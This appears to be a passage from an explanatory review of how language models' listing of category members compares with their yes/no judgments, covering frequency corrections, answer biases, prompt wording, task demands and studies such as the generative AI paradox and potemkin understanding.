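The raw score ranks chair above quince because "chair" is a common word that gets a little probability in almost any context, while "quince" is rare everywhere. The corrected score gives the two fruits equal scores and chair a much lower one, because each fruit is 100 times more likely as a right answer than as a wrong one. The correction raises the AUROC over these three items from 50% to 100%.

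### The assumption about r

No experiment on a language model could refute the theorem itself, because some value of r will make the equation true whatever probabilities the model gives for Yes, for the item as a right answer and for the item as a wrong one. Predicting anything about real models from the theorem also requires an assumption about r.

Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1. They reason that how often an agent says a word depends mainly on how common the word is, both when the agent answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly. They acknowledge that the assumption is hard to check, because nobody can calculate r even for fairly simple examples.

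The assumption is stronger than it needs to be, because r only has to be the same for every item. If r were 0.01 for every item, each corrected score would be off by the same amount, and neither the correlation nor the AUROC would change. Something like this is quite likely. There are far more non-fruits than fruits, so a typical non-fruit should get a smaller share of the wrong answers than a typical fruit gets of the right ones, which would put r well below 1.

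But r may differ between items, as the apple in the table shows. If r is exactly 1, the validator's odds for apple are 100 to 1, which leaves about 1% of the agent's confidence for views in which apples are not fruit. To reach an overall 0.004 as a wrong answer, the agent would have to name apples about 40% of the time under those views when asked for a non-fruit, which is hard to believe. "Apple" is a common word, but it dominates lists of fruit because it is the stock example of a fruit, and an agent that no longer thought it was one would have little reason to keep mentioning it. If the agent named apples only 1% of the time under those views, r would be about 0.025, and the corrected score would rise to 8.3 while the validator's log-odds stayed at 4.6.

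Borderline items could err the other way. An agent that gives two-to-one odds that olives are fruit might still rarely offer them as an example, and might name them more readily when asked for something that people could mistake for a fruit. Suppose it names olives with probability 0.0006 when asked for a right answer and 0.006 when asked for a wrong one. The corrected score is −2.3, which suggests a non-member, although the validator answers Yes with log-odds of 0.7. Here r is 20.

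Some evidence suggests that models choose near misses when they have to avoid the right answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that negating a factual prompt suppresses the original answer but largely keeps its type, so the model might replace "Madrid" with "Paris". If listing prompts work similarly, a model asked for something that isn't a fruit would be more likely to name a vegetable than a chair, and r would be higher for items close to the category's edge.

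The human norms also suggest that correcting for word frequency leaves most of the typicality effect in place. For fruit, Uyeda and Mandler found that how often people list an item had a rank correlation of .74 with its typicality but only .16 with its word frequency. Typicality and word frequency were unrelated, at .01. Across all 28 categories, these three correlations averaged .55, .32 and .20. The frequency correlations are probably too low, because the word counts don't distinguish the fruit "orange" from the color. Even so, most of the typicality effect for fruit would remain after correcting for general word frequency, and the same may be true of models.

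This variation doesn't have to lower the correlation between generator and validator scores. If the most typical members also get the highest validator scores, the two sets of scores still rise together when those members' corrected scores are inflated. A good correlation after correction is therefore weak evidence that r is constant.

### How much the correction recovers

The corrected score needs an estimate of how likely each item is as a wrong answer, and Rodriguez and colleagues tried two. The negative-prompt version asks the model for an incorrect answer and uses the item's probability in that context. The unconditional version takes less computation and uses the item's probability without any question, as a measure of how common the word is. In the fruit example, "chair" is only twice as likely as "quince" after the listing prompt. If "chair" is 50 times as common in general, the corrected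 score for "quince" is 25 times as high as the score for "chair".

Both estimates have weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues expect the negative prompt to be less reliable than the ordinary one, because developers put little effort into training models to give wrong answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open models often ignore a negation, for example by completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation weakened the preference for the wrong word, but not always by enough. If a model asked for a non-fruit still tended to say "apple", the correction would subtract too much from the most typical members, counteracting the inflation described above.

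The unconditional estimate ignores the category, so "chair" gets the same deduction in a list of fruit as in a list of furniture. Holtzman and colleagues also found that unconditional estimates "vary wildly", so they measured the base rate after a short prompt from the same kind of task.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested both versions on Rosch's ten categories with Gemma-2-9b-it, a nine-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions. They did no further training for this test. The figures are averages over categories, with standard errors:

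| Generator score | Generator AUROC | Correlation with validator (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 66.9 ± 2.6 | 31.5 ± 2.6 |
| Unconditional correction | 77.7 ± 2.2 | 50.0 ± 2.7 |
| Negative-prompt correction | 81.2 ± 4.0 | 48.0 ± 5.4 |

A real member outranks a non-member about two times in three with the raw score, and about four times in five with the negative-prompt correction. The two corrections perform too similarly, given the errors, to say which is better for categories. Either way, a good part of the apparent disagreement between the model's lists and its judgments came from treating listing probabilities as measures of belief.

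On Python exercises, however, which were tested with the larger Gemma-4-31b-it, the unconditional correction raised the AUROC from 65.7 to 72.9 but lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4. Rodriguez and colleagues write that both corrections improved both measures on every task, but their own figures contradict this. The correction also leaves the model's lists unchanged, since it only changes how researchers read the probabilities. To change what the model produces, Rodriguez and colleagues built the correction into a training method called FLORA.

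Even after correction, a substantial gap remains between the generator and the validator on Rosch's categories. The validator's AUROC is 94.9, which is 28 points above the raw generator score's. The negative-prompt correction closes about half of that gap, and the unconditional correction closes about two fifths. A correlation of 50 is also modest. Within a category, a linear fit to the corrected scores would explain roughly a quarter of the variation in the validator's scores, compared with a tenth for the raw scores. Qwen-3.5-9B did somewhat worse on the same categories even with a correction, with a generator AUROC of 73.5 and a correlation of 42.9, although its validator reached 95.6.

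The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each possible cause contributes to the remaining inconsistency. Some of it may come from differences in r, and some from poor estimates of the wrong-answer probabilities. Some is probably real disagreement, where the model tends to produce items it would reject or has trouble producing items it would accept. Some may also come from the validator's score, because a yes/no answer can change for reasons unrelated to membership, and correcting the generator would not remove that effect.

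## What moves a yes/no answer about membership

A validator's score for "Is an olive a kind of fruit?" depends on what the model has learned about olives, how readily it answers Yes to any question, how the question is worded and what came earlier in the conversation. Any of the last three can make the answer contradict the model's lists, even if the model has learned the category correctly.

### Ranking and threshold

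The validator's scores put items in order, and a cutoff, usually zero, turns that order into answers. Suppose a model gives six items the scores in the first column below, and that some change in the prompt then lowers every score by 3 or raises every score by 2:

| Item | Original score | Lowered by 3 | Raised by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| quince | 2.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| olive | 1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
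| carrot | −1.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| potato | −3.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| chair | −5.0 | −8.0 | −3.0 |

The model gets all six right with the original scores. With the lowered scores, it answers no for quinces and olives, and with the raised scores, it answers yes for carrots. Every fruit still scores higher than every non-fruit in all three columns, so the AUROC stays at 100%. Moving the cutoff to −3 would correct both errors in the second column.

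Lowering a log-odds score by 3 divides the odds of Yes by about 20. The odds for apple fall from 55:1 to about 2.7:1, so the answer is still Yes. A general lean toward Yes or No therefore mostly changes the answers for items that were already near the cutoff.

Overall accuracy can hide a bias toward one answer. In the second column, the model is right about four of the six items, but it gets all three non-fruits right and only one of the three fruits. To account for this, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports the lower of the accuracies for the two groups, which would be 33% here and zero for a model that always gave the same answer.

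On Rosch's categories, Gemma-2-9b-it combines an AUROC of 94.9% with an accuracy of only 87.1% at a cutoff of zero, and Qwen-3.5-9B's figures are 95.6% and 87.9%. It is tempting to blame the difference on a badly placed cutoff, but accuracy is usually lower than AUROC even at the best cutoff. If the test has equal numbers of members and non-members, and the scores of each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, then:

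best possible accuracy = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2 )

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The formula gives 87.6% for Gemma and 88.6% for Qwen. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but the results suggest zero is already close to the best cutoff for both models. Most of their errors on these categories probably come from the ranking or from doubtful labels.

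The cutoff matters more in other cases. After Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma on examples where its generator and validator agreed, its AUROC on Rosch's categories barely changed, at 94.7%, but its accuracy fell to 80.1%. The formula would still allow an accuracy of about 87%, so the training seems to have shifted the scores without changing their order much. The cutoff also lowered the untrained Gemma's accuracy when it judged whether a text followed a set of instructions. Its AUROC of 78.4% would allow an accuracy of about 71%, but its actual accuracy was only 59.7%. The prompt for that task included the rule "If you are uncertain, output NO", which would likely lower the scores.

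A model that rarely accepts its own answers isn't necessarily biased towards No. Llama-3.2-3B accepted only 5% of its own top answers in the hypernym test and 3.3% on trivia questions. But when Rodriguez and colleagues gave it the correct trivia answers, it preferred Yes to No every time. A general bias towards No could not produce both trivia results. On trivia, at least, the low acceptance rate more likely comes from the text the model generated or from how the researchers scored its replies.

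### A preference for one answer

One way to detect a lean toward Yes or No is to ask both a question and its negation. A model that answers Yes to "Is an olive a fruit?" should answer No to "Is an olive something other than a fruit?" If it answers No to both, at least one answer comes from something other than its information about olives.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models, like people answering surveys, tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, answered questions about legal texts. In one format, the model chose between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". In another, it answered Yes or No to a question about the first option. In English, all five models chose the first option less often in the yes/no format. GPT-4o chose it for 2,129 of 3,394 questions when both options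 were named and for 1,249 in the yes/no format.

Braun's published counts show four of the five models leaning towards Yes, although Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. Braun also asked every question in the forms "Do you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?" A consistent model would answer No to exactly one of the two, so half of its answers would be No. GPT-4o answered No 51% of the time, and the other four models did so 35% to 40% of the time.

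The two conclusions differ because of the baseline. Braun compared how often the model answered No to the "disagree" question with how often it had chosen the second option in the two-option format, even though No now meant the first. The yes/no format clearly changed the answers, but a bias toward the word "no" doesn't explain how they changed. The first option may have had an advantage in the two-option format because it came first.

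Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. Huang also varied whether the prompt listed Yes or No first, to distinguish a preference for a word from a preference for a position. A further test replaced Yes and No with neutral labels such as A and B, which can reveal a preference for the affirmative verdict regardless of its label.

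Each of these pulls ranges from −1 to 1, where zero means no effect. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for position. When the prompt listed Yes first, these added up to −0.91, so the model almost always said No, whichever way the question was asked. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no pull towards either word but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Swapping the questions and the order of the options would not have revealed that pull towards the affirmative. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one measurable pull, though those of Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning were all small.

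Pulls this large are unlikely for "Is a robin a bird?" because, unlike a moral dilemma, it has an agreed answer. A question about an olive is closer to Huang's cases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* also points out that the direction of the lean varies from model to model, so no single adjustment would suit every validator. Researchers can often remove a constant lean by calibration, for instance by choosing the cutoff on items with known answers, but that would not help if the lean changed with the wording of the question.

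### The wording of the question

In the 2025 hypernym test, Rodriguez and colleagues changed the yes/no question along with the naming prompt, and the untrained Gemma-2-2B's correlation ranged from 78.0 to 53.6:

| Yes/no question | Naming prompt used with it | Correlation (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it the case that poodles are mammals?" | "poodles are a kind of" | 78.0 |
| "Do you think poodles are mammals?" | "Complete the sentence: poodles are a kind of" | 76.4 |
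| "In your view, are poodles mammals?" | "I love poodles and other" | 68.4 |
| "Deep down in your bones, do you believe that poodles are a mammal?" | a long sentence ending "contrary to appearances, poodles are actually" | 53.6 |

Since an equal shift in every validator score leaves the correlation alone, the drop to 53.6 must come from wordings that affected some pairs more than others. At least part of the effect is probably on the naming side, since "contrary to appearances" invites a surprising category and "mammals" is not a surprising thing to say about poodles. To measure the validator's share, researchers would have to keep the naming prompt fixed and change only the question. (Training raises the correlation for all four pairs, but does not make them equal.)

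Solved examples in a prompt are also part of its wording. The yes/no prompt for Rosch's categories begins with four, two answered Yes and two No, so repetition doesn't favor either answer. However, one of them states that an apple is a kind of fruit, which reveals the answer for an item that is almost certainly in the test. All four are also easy, such as that a car is not a fruit or that a dog is an animal, so they don't show how strictly to judge harder cases like olives. The trivia prompt for models without instruction training has only one solved example, answered Yes. That may have contributed to Llama accepting every correct trivia answer, although Gemma-2-2B was given the same example and accepted only 63.7%.

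### Task demands

Answering a question about a fact can take abilities beyond knowing the fact. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call these extra requirements task demands, a term from developmental psychology. A child who has the ability a test is meant to measure may still fail because they misunderstood the question or couldn't keep all of its parts in mind.

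To answer "Is an olive a kind of fruit?", a model has to interpret the question, use what it has learned about olives and express the result as Yes or No. Completing "Olives are a kind of" is closer to its original training, which was predicting the next word. A small model such as Gemma-2-2B could complete the sentence with "fruit" but answer the question wrongly because of the extra steps.

Hu and Frank predicted from this account that added demands would hurt weaker models more. They tested this on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. They measured word prediction either directly, from the probability of a passage's last word, or by asking the model which word was most likely to come next. They measured grammatical judgment either directly, by comparing the probabilities of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or by asking which was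 more correct. Models generally did better when measured directly, but this gap was smaller in larger models. For word prediction, it also shrank during one model's training. However, the relation between size and the gap was not statistically significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and the Pythia models mostly didn't follow the pattern.

Hu and Frank also compared producing an answer with choosing between given options, and counted production as the more demanding task. The account could therefore explain either a model's failure to list quince, because listing is hard, or its denial that olives are fruit, because answering questions is hard. It explains little unless researchers decide in advance which prompt is more demanding. Hu and Frank acknowledge that their notion of a demand is informal, and none of their tasks involved category membership. The account would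 have better support if the gap between naming and judging the same items shrank as model size increased.

Hu and Levy (2023) compared direct and prompted measures in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation, all now far behind current systems. For grammar, the direct measure was whether the model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". One prompted version asked for a Yes or No answer about each sentence separately, and another showed both sentences and asked which was better.

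The direct measure nearly always did best. When prompted, models that scored above chance did better comparing two sentences than judging one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, which is a reason to be cautious about Gemma's No on olives.

However, comparing sentences may have worked better partly because a comparison needs no cutoff between Yes and No. A model that judged sentences separately had to prefer Yes for the good one and No for the bad one. If it said Yes to both, it got only half credit, even if it was more confident about the good one. The poor results for separate judgments could therefore come partly from a bias towards one answer and partly from difficulty using what the model had learned about grammar.

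The direct method also works better for grammar than for categories. Swapping "has" for "have" replaces one common word with another and leaves the rest of the sentence the same, so the comparison mostly isolates grammar. "A quince is a fruit" and "A chair is a fruit" also differ in how common "quince" and "chair" are, so comparing their probabilities would require a frequency correction. A direct probability therefore isn't necessarily a purer measure of category knowledge than a yes/no answer.

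*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse of Hu and Levy's result. It tested Flan-T5, Qwen and other models on inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Prompting gave higher accuracy than direct probabilities for nearly all the models. But accuracy was the share of True responses across all items, so a general lean towards True could have raised the prompted scores. In several cases the correlation between the two methods' accuracies was near zero or negative, which suggests that they were not measuring the same ability.

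Neither this result nor the older ones settle how task demands affect the strongest current models. Companies often withhold the probabilities needed to test this directly. OpenAI, for example, restricted access to them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### The model's own earlier answers

In the hypernym and Rosch tests, each yes/no question is asked separately, without the model's earlier answers in the prompt. In ordinary use, a person may ask a model whether olives are fruit just after it has answered another question about olives, and that earlier answer is then part of the model's input.

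Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The test covered 120 subjects, including 30 foods, with six yes/no questions about each. The foods include olives and tomatoes, and the questions about them include "Would you call x a fruit?" and "Would you call x a vegetable?" Armstrong asked one question, inserted either Yes or No as the model's answer, and then asked a different question about the same subject. The effect is the difference between the two resulting scores:

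shift = log-odds of Yes after an inserted Yes − log-odds of Yes after an inserted No

The two conversations differed in a single token, which changed the probability of Yes on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models and 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B. These averages probably understate the effect on doubtful items. When Armstrong asked the second question alone, instruction-tuned models gave their answer a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of cases, which left little room for it to rise.

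The direction of the shift depended on the model and the prompt. In Qwen3-0.6B, an inserted Yes made a second Yes more likely for every pair of questions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it did so for 12% of pairs under a prompt to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey, and for 81% under a prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant. Some decreases make sense, since a person who has just called an olive a fruit might be less willing to call it a vegetable. But the questions meant the same thing under both prompts, so their meaning can't explain the difference between 12% and 81%.

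Armstrong also found a pattern of internal activity that carries the influence of the earlier answer. In some models, removing this pattern also changed answers to questions asked without an earlier question. Qwen3-1.7B kept the same answer to only 60% of these, even with the version of the method that least damaged its general language ability. This suggests that the influence of an earlier answer and a model's general lean towards Yes or No partly share a mechanism, at least in some small models.

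Armstrong inserted the first answers, and all of them were Yes or No. The results therefore don't show what happens when a model lists olives as a fruit and then judges them in the same conversation. Listing them might make a Yes more likely, or less likely in a model where earlier answers have the opposite effect. Asking the two questions in separate conversations measures the gap between listing and judging more cleanly, because the list can't influence the judgment.

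### Borderline items

None of these influences is likely to change a capable model's answer about apples or chairs, whose scores should be far from the cutoff. They are more likely to change its answers about olives, tomatoes and lamps, and people also judge items like these inconsistently.

The students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study often changed their minds about items of middling typicality. They gave 60 answers for each item over two sessions about a month apart. A separate group of 24 students rated typicality on a scale where 10 was the highest. Items rated more typical didn't always get more Yes answers. In one list, an item with an average typicality of 8.04 got a Yes in only 47% of answers, while another with an average of 7.33 got a Yes in 87%.

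Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed these data and found that the chance of a Yes mostly followed a threshold curve, rising with an item's typicality and changing most steeply around a cutoff. Hampton traced some exceptions to unfamiliar items and to associations that affect typicality but not membership. People's yes/no answers thus also seem to involve something like a score and a cutoff, and a person's answer about an item near the cutoff can change from one month to the next.

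Tomatoes are doubtful members of two categories. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* ranks them last of ten fruits in typicality, and reports that people in another of Hampton's studies only just excluded them from the vegetables. Lamps are less doubtful as furniture. The chapter ranks them fifth of ten, behind bookcases and ahead of cushions, and Rodriguez and colleagues give a lamp as their example of a less usual member.

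Any accuracy figure on Rosch's categories depends on how researchers label borderline items. If one item in five is borderline and people split evenly on those items, about half of their answers to them will count as wrong whichever label the researchers choose. That lowers accuracy by ten percentage points even if nobody misunderstands any category. Gemma's error rate was 12.9%. If its errors are mostly on borderline items such as lamps and rugs, it may be doing about as well as a person would, but if they include clear members such as chairs and apples, it is doing much worse. A human score on the same items would help show which is closer to the truth.

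Gemma-2-2B's No about olives could count as an error in three senses. It is wrong by the botanical definition, it may differ from what most people would say, and it contradicts the model's own completion of "Olives are a kind of". Only the contradiction bears on the generator–validator gap, and it can be detected without labeling the correct answer. But people also contradict themselves on borderline items, so a fair test would measure whether the model does so more often than people do, and whether it also does so on clear items.

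The nearest counterpart to questioning people in a second session is asking the model again in a fresh conversation with new wording. Repeating the same prompt is a poor test because the model would give essentially the same probabilities each time. If its answer about olives changed with the wording while its answer about apples stayed the same, the model would be inconsistent in much the same way that people are.

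Researchers could also compare the model's probability of Yes with the share of people who say Yes. For the item that got a Yes in 47% of answers, a probability of 0.5 would match people well, while 0.99 and 0.01 would both be overconfident. Ratings are another option, since they need no cutoff. In Huang's study, a model's ratings under equivalent wordings typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the pulls on yes/no answers reached 0.9. But a rating of how well something fits a category measures typicality as much as membership. Calcium would again be a problem, because it is a metal but people rate it as a poor example of a metal.

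## The generative AI paradox and tests of concept use

If a model lists olives as fruit and then denies that olives are fruit, the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. The model could be a good generator and a poor validator, or the other way round. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) proposes that current models tend to be better at generating than at validating. People usually understand a kind of work before they can produce it expertly, so far more people can follow a detective novel than can write one. West and colleagues argue that generative models need not follow this order, because their training directly rewards reproducing expert text or images and rewards understanding only where it helps with that.

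The hypothesis compares models with people. If g is a score for generation on a task t, and u is a score for understanding on the same task, it states:

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Under the generative AI paradox hypothesis, a person who generates as well as the model should understand that kind of output better than the model does, by more than some reasonably large margin ε. The hypothesis can hold even if the model understands better than it generates. For example, a model that writes acceptable summaries 80% of the time and recognizes correct ones 90% of the time still fits the hypothesis if people who write equally good summaries recognize correct ones 99% of the time. The model also doesn't have to contradict itself about any single item, so support for the paradox is only indirect evidence of a generator–validator gap.

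### Choosing answers and answering questions

West and colleagues tested understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model does a task once by writing an answer and once by choosing the right answer from several candidates. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 thirteen language datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. Crowd workers judged whether the written answers were acceptable and did the multiple-choice versions themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on 7 datasets.

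The human writing score is weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from reference answers already in the datasets, so different people wrote and chose the answers. Some reference answers are also very short. For example, the answer to why a man had a drink after a rough day at work was just "Settle down". A person trying to write a good answer might well have done better.

The models did much worse when the wrong options were harder. On XSUM, a set of news summaries, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options came from unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly false. Random guessing among five or fewer options would do better, so GPT-4 was probably biased toward the false summaries, perhaps because of their style, since GPT-4 had written them and people had written the correct ones.

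For images, the generator and the judge were different systems. Midjourney produced pictures from text prompts. Versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well a picture matches a text, chose between two pictures.

| Source of the prompts | Midjourney succeeded | Best model at choosing | People at choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 85.4% | 99.3% |
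| T2ICompBench | 71.2% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
| DrawBench | 62.6% | 84.5% | 100% |

In every row, the models score higher at choosing than Midjourney does at generating, although guessing would already give 50% at choosing. The last column supports the hypothesis, because people do better still. When both pictures came from the same prompt and one had a subtle mistake, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to about 69%, while people stayed between 86% and 100%. West and colleagues didn't ask people to draw anything. They assumed that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's quality, which is reasonable but untested. Because one system drew the pictures and another judged them, the image results can't show that any model disagrees with itself.

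In the interrogative test, the model produces something and then answers questions about it. For XSUM, it wrote an article to fit a given summary, then picked the summary that matched its article. West and colleagues kept only texts that people had verified as correct. Both GPT models still often made mistakes, and people answered the same questions more accurately even though they hadn't written the texts. For images, people answered 96% to 98% of questions about Midjourney's pictures correctly. The best vision model on each set got 85% to 93%, and Google's Bard got 56% to 74%.

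A full human comparison would have people answer questions about their own writing. West and colleagues didn't collect this data and assumed people would score near-perfectly, which is probably right for simple facts. A few of their examples of GPT-4's errors are debatable, though. In a story about three friends building a house, GPT-4 said the plumbing came after the walls and roof. They marked this wrong because builders usually put plumbing in first, but the story mentions the walls and roof before the plumbing.

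Most of these tasks have little in common with listing the members of a category. The nearest equivalent of the selective test would be to ask which of "olive", "hammer" and "lamp" is a fruit, then replace "hammer" with "carrot" to make the question harder. Harder options should have the same effect here, because a validator's accuracy on fruit depends on which non-fruits are in the test. Gemma's high AUROC on Rosch's categories might be lower if more of the non-members were near misses. The comparison with people could also be applied here, but it would require people who list as accurately as the model and then judge the same items.

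### Correct definitions and wrong instances

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied something much closer to category membership. They tested 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku and the slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then correctly identified its own verse as not rhyming.

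The term "potemkin understanding" comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors. Mancoridis and colleagues define it formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to every piece of text that counts as valid and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is f*, and people can misinterpret the concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly must hold f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its f differs from f*.

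They used definitions as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined all 32 concepts and got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then measured how often each model failed to use the concepts it had defined correctly. The failure rate was 0.55 for classifying instances and 0.40 for both generating and editing them.

The classification figure is on a different scale from the others. Guessing on a yes/no question gives a 50% error rate, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the errors so that guessing would score 1:

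scaled rate = 2 × error rate, so error rate = 0.55 / 2 = 27.5%

The models therefore classified about 72.5% of the instances correctly. The generation rate is not doubled, so it means that 40% of attempts failed. On the published figures models look worse at classifying than at generating, and on raw error rates they look better. Neither comparison is quite fair, because a guesser would do far better on the yes/no question than on the writing task. (The conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but its scores for the seven models average 0.55.)

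The results also differ by subject. Averaging the seven models' scores, with the doubling removed, gives:

| Subject | Errors when classifying | Failures when generating |
|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% |

In game theory, the models were fairly good at judging examples but poor at generating them, probably because the generation prompts were so demanding. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. A model can understand Pareto optimality and still fail to build that table. The literary prompts also added requirements, such as writing about friendship in dialogue that uses the word "gravity". A prompt like "name a fruit" has no such requirements, so the 40%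 failure rate is weak evidence about ordinary listing.

For psychological biases, the pattern is reversed. To generate examples, the models only had to write text that showed two named biases and avoided a third, and the biases could be as obvious as possible. To classify, they had to decide whether the writer of a real post from Reddit's r/AmIOverreacting showed a given bias. The correct label was the majority view of three psychologists, and such posts surely include many borderline cases.

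### Judging one's own examples

Wrong classifications could come from a model that consistently applies a slightly mistaken idea of the concept, or from one that applies different ideas on different occasions. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model judge its own examples. The model first produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept, such as a pair of words that do or don't form a slant rhyme. The researchers then asked it, in a new query, whether that example was an instance of the concept. Nine models each produced five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts, for a total of 2,880 examples.

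The incoherence score is the share of examples on which the two answers disagree, again doubled so that guessing scores 1. It uses no outside labels, so it is a slightly different form of the binary measure of consistency.

| Model | Reasoning model | Incoherence score | Examples in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.64 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 0.61 | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 0.19 | 9.5% |
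| o1-mini | yes | 0.16 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | no | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 0.09 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0.04 | 2% |
| o3-mini | yes | 0.03 | 1.5% |

The average score is 0.22, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for much of it, and the other seven models average 0.11. These two did worst on game theory, where GPT-4o scored 0.88 and Claude 1.04. A model that classified all ten examples of a concept the same way would score 1, since it would be wrong about five of them. Claude may have called nearly everything an instance, or it may have produced faulty examples and then identified the faults, as GPT-4o did with its verse. The score can't distinguish these possibilities because it combines both kinds of example.

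Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have the two lowest scores. The best comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because they share a base model. R1 disagreed with itself on 2% of examples and V3 on 6.5%, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from answering in one step. A model that writes out what a slant rhyme is and then checks the two words can correct its initial judgment. Writing out these steps would also reduce the task demands of a yes/no question.

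However, the improvement may come from the generator instead. A reasoning model can draft an example, check it against the definition and discard it before answering. Because the model has already checked the examples it lists, its later agreement with them is little evidence about whether quick listing and quick judging draw on the same information. Reasoning also isn't necessary for a low score, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, which didn't use it, did better than o1-mini.

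R1 almost never disagreed with itself, but it misclassified 23.5% of the prepared examples, partly because the two tests used different items. When R1 makes its own examples, it can choose clear ones, just as a model asked for a fruit can keep naming apples. Its classification error rate was 9% in game theory, 20% for literary techniques and 41% for the Reddit posts. The posts' labels are the least certain, so R1's overall error rate probably overstates how badly it understands these concepts.

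Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea, but their scores show only conflicting behaviour, which a single representation could also produce. The inconsistency is also a problem for their framework, in which each interpretation f assigns one verdict to each piece of text. A model that accepts an example in one query and rejects it in another therefore has no single f to compare with f*.

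Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a second automatic test, which starts from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model answered an exam question correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them. It also rewrote its answers to include a subtle error. It then graded both versions, and any grade that differed from the expected one counted as a failure. The average scaled rate was 0.62, which is a raw rate of 31%. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model approves a wrong answer that was meant to be right. But some of the counted failures may have little to do with concepts, since a model can make an arithmetic mistake or fail to introduce the error it was supposed to add.

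The reasoning models had no advantage on this test, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.62 for the other six. o3-mini, which disagreed with only 1.5% of its own instances and non-instances, failed on 33% of these grades. The contrast may be due to the test's prompts, which invited every model to reason before answering and could have helped the other models catch up. It may also be because the validator had to find errors that the generator had deliberately made hard to see.

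### Objections and later tests

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling the error rates makes them look bigger and harder to interpret. Doubling lets readers see at once how far a score is from guessing, but a reader who takes 0.55 as a failure rate will think that models misclassified most of the examples. The post's correction mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates too, which Mancoridis and colleagues hadn't doubled, so it reports a generation failure rate of 20% instead of 40%.

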